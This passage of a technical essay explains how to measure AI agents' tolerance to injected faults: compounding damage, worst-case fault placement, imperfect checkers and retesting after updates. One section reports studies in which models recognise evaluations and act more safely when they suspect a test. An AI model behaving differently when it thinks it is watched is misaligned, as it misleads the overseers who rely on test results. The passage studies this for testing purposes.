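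A tester who measures the effect of one surprise and uses this model to calculate the rest will get the wrong answer if damage accumulates. Suppose an agent absorbs the first surprise with probability 0.99, but error messages crowd out its instructions, and the probabilities for the next two fall to 0.97 and 0.93. It then keeps its guarantee on 96% of runs with two surprises and 89% with three, so its tolerance number for 90% reliability is two. A tester who measured only the first surprise and assumed independence would have calculated ten.

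A related problem arises in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer hopes that the agent will fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a harmful task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step ten times out of ten. The paper calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. In a tolerance test, damage that remains after a surprise similarly lowers the number of surprises that the same results can support.

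A shared cause can also make separate safeguards fail together. Suppose a refund agent breaks its guarantee only if two checks both miss a wrong price, and each check misses 3% of wrong prices. Both fail 0.09% of the time if they miss independently, but 3% of the time if both miss exactly the prices in an unfamiliar currency. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show why their bound requires a limit on the success rate after every possible history, not just on average.

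The remedy is to run the agent with the full number of surprises instead of multiplying results from single surprises. To save time, a tester could start some runs from a saved state in which the agent has already absorbed three surprises. But if the saved states are in better condition than those the agent reaches in use, the estimate will be too high. The method in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* has the same weakness, because it assumes without testing that success rates measured from prepared states also limit those in deployment.

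Dependence between runs causes a different error. If a tester repeats five tasks about twelve times each, the 60 runs contain much less information than 60 different tasks. A weakness that affects one task in 20 has a 77% chance of being absent from all five. Field data can also vary more than independent events would. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. After allowing for this, the researchers could no longer tell whether Waymo's apparent improvement was real.

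### How large a number an operator needs

Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls per run and each call has an independent 5% chance of a fault. It meets three faults on average, but some runs contain many more. The number $N$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(N \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{60}{j}\, 0.05^{j}\, 0.95^{60-j}.$$

At most five faults occur in 92% of runs and at most six in 97%, so an operator who wants to cover 95% of runs needs a tolerance of six. If the agent also keeps its guarantee in at least 95% of the runs with up to six faults, the chance that a run fails is at most about 8%, with 3% coming from runs with more than six faults and 5% from the rest.

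That is a demanding requirement. If the agent absorbs faults independently, it has to absorb each one with a probability of at least 99.15%. But an agent can have a much smaller tolerance number and still do well. The agent that absorbs each fault with probability 0.97 has a tolerance number of three for 90% reliability, and 35% of runs contain more than three faults. It nevertheless keeps its guarantee on

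$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.03)^{60} \approx 91\%$$

of all runs, because it usually survives the fourth fault and the fifth as well. A tester should therefore publish the pass rate at every number of surprises along with the tolerance number. An operator can then combine the pass rates with the expected faults:

$$P(\text{guarantee holds}) = \sum_j P(N=j)\,q(j).$$

This formula also makes rare combinations of faults practical to test. If only one call in 1,000 fails, a 60-call run contains three or more faults about once in 30,000 runs. Getting 59 such runs by chance would take about 1.8 million runs, but an injector can produce them in 59. Pan and colleagues describe this kind of accelerated testing, in which engineers create harsh conditions to learn how a system fails.

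The calculation depends on how faults are spread over time. If the same 5% of calls fail in outages that each block five calls in a row, about 12% of runs contain two or more outages, and a tolerance of six covers only about 88% of runs. Operators therefore need to log when faults happen as well as how many there are.

### The worst of 19,600 placements

Three surprises can fall within 50 steps in

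$$\binom{50}{3} = 19{,}600$$

different ways. If the injector picks one at random for each run, the pass rate is an average over all of them. Suppose an agent always fails for 196 of these placements, perhaps because the surprises arrive just as it confirms a payment, and always succeeds otherwise. Its pass rate is 99%, and it would probably pass a test for 95% reliability that allowed a few failures. Yet someone who could choose the timing would make it fail every time.

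Random placement suits accidents, as long as real faults arrive at similarly random times. For attacks, the tester needs the pass rate at the worst placement. Testing all 19,600 placements with 59 runs each would take more than 1.1 million runs, so the tester has to select some. Testing only the 48 placements with three surprises in a row would take 2,832 runs at the same rate. Other useful placements put all three at the start, or immediately before an action that the agent can't undo. The tester can also search for dangerous placements using falsification, described earlier for learned controllers.

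Any placement that looks bad needs a second test with new runs. If an agent passes 95% of the time at all 48 consecutive placements and the tester tries each one ten times, there is a 99% chance that the agent will fail at least twice at one or more of them by luck. Even after retesting, the lowest pass rate found is only an upper bound on the true worst case. The tester should report the results for random placements separately from those for the worst placement found.

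### Counting what reached the agent

Many injectors set a fault rate per call instead of a number of faults per run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses six rates from 0 to 0.5, applied at each tool step. Testing six rates gives more detail than testing one, but it doesn't fix the uneven exposure seen in the MCP-Injector tests, because two agents tested at the same rate can still encounter very different numbers of faults.

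An injector that delivers a fixed number of faults at planned steps removes most of this difference. It can also give every agent the same schedule, which makes comparisons fairer. But the agent still controls how long the run lasts. If the third fault is due at call 12 and the agent finishes after nine calls, only two faults reach it. A cautious tester would leave out successful runs that received too few faults but keep the failed ones. If the failed runs were left out too, an agent that collapsed after two faults would never count as having failed a test with three. Placing every fault within the first few calls avoids most incomplete runs but leaves the effects of late faults untested.

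Even a fault injected at the planned time can test different things in different runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false information into retail and airline customer service tasks. In one kind of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight when the reservation is unchanged. One agent may reread the reservation before telling the customer that the change succeeded, another may reread it only afterwards, and a third may never reread it.

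In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Only in those 17 could the agent have ignored a warning when it first used the information. He et al. recommend reporting the two groups separately, which requires a detailed log. Automatic analysis of the logs could identify whether an agent had relied on the false information, but could not reliably identify when it first did so.

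### Surprises that nobody injected

A tolerance number applies only to the kind of surprise tested. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests five agent configurations ten times each on twelve kinds of fault. On average, the configurations passed 8.6 to 10 of every ten runs with tool execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 of every ten with poor-quality data. A single number for both would depend mainly on how many faults of each kind the test contained. Each kind therefore needs its own number, and combinations need separate tests, because an agent may handle a timeout or a wrong price alone but fail when both occur.

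Testers can't list every possible fault, but they can estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance is below 10%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 10% after each run without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 90% after each run with one. While the true chance is still 10% or more, the bets don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20. If the money grows that much, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is now below 10%.

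The tester may check the gambler's money after every session without weakening the guarantee, which isn't true of a 59-run test. If no failures appear, the simple version takes 32 sessions, but on records of coding agents, which contained 538 categories of failure, the full method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to get below 10%.

The result applies only to tasks like those in the test. Li and colleagues use reweighting to correct for tests that deliberately include some tasks more often than they occur in real use. If a kind of task makes up 10% of the test but 1% of real use, each task of that kind counts a tenth as much as it otherwise would. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a similar correction for classes of operating conditions. Both corrections need a good estimate of real use, and they can't give weight to a condition that never appears in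 the test.

### Checks that miss failures

With hundreds of runs, the tester will probably use a program or another language model to check whether the agent kept its guarantee. If this checker misses a fifth of all failures, 59 runs without a reported failure support a reliability of about 94% instead of 95%. It may miss a larger share of rare and subtle failures, which are harder to recognise.

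People can correct the error by reviewing a random sample of runs, including some that passed. Li and colleagues tested this with their method for new kinds of failure. It reduced the average number of sessions people had to label from 3,045 to 896, but the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The approach makes sense when running the agent is much cheaper than reviewing its runs. It also assumes that the reviewers are right.

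### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave more carefully if it suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was working on, and that in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested.

*SayDo* (2026) compares runs with and without such suspicions in tests of models that control robots. In runs on hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test 19% of the time when it gave a single response and 6% of the time when it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, the model would act safely in 76% of runs in a test that it always recognised, but in 61% of runs in real use. But the most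 obviously dangerous tasks may have been the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. In one run, the model guessed that it was in a simulated test and considered refusing, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' reasoning changed how often they acted covertly in one study, but had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models in another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate of suspicion stated in the reasoning as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, since a model may do so without writing it down.

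Fault injection can itself reveal to a model that it is being tested. For instance, MCP-Injector labels the responses it alters so that logging software can distinguish them from real faults, and testers have to hide these labels from the model. Implausible faults, such as random words in the middle of a price list, may also reveal the test, so it is better to copy faults from real logs and insert them into realistic tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models recognise a given test, which could help testers choose between designs.

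None of this guarantees that the model behaves the same way in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A tester who publishes a tolerance number should give separate pass rates for runs where the model said it suspected a test and runs where it didn't, and compare both with results from real use once those are available.

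### After an update

Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. A new model may handle timeouts better and wrong prices worse, and even a small change to the prompt may alter how often the agent retries. So the tester can't combine runs of the old and new versions to reach 59.

Repeating the whole test after every update may take too many runs. If extra surprises never help the agent, the tester can repeat the test only at the largest number of surprises the agent passed before, using the same tasks and fault schedules. A short test may not give a clear result, so *AgentAssay* (2026) allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its example, the agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at 78.9%, so the tester needs more runs before approving the update.

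This works only if the tester knows that something has changed. The company that hosts a model may update it without telling every user, and a tool's owner may change the format of its answers. A daily test of ten runs can catch large changes. If an agent's reliability at its claimed tolerance falls from 98% to 80%, the test has an 89% chance of including at least one failure. If reliability falls only to 95%, the chance is 40%, and even an unchanged agent would produce at least one failure on 18% of days.
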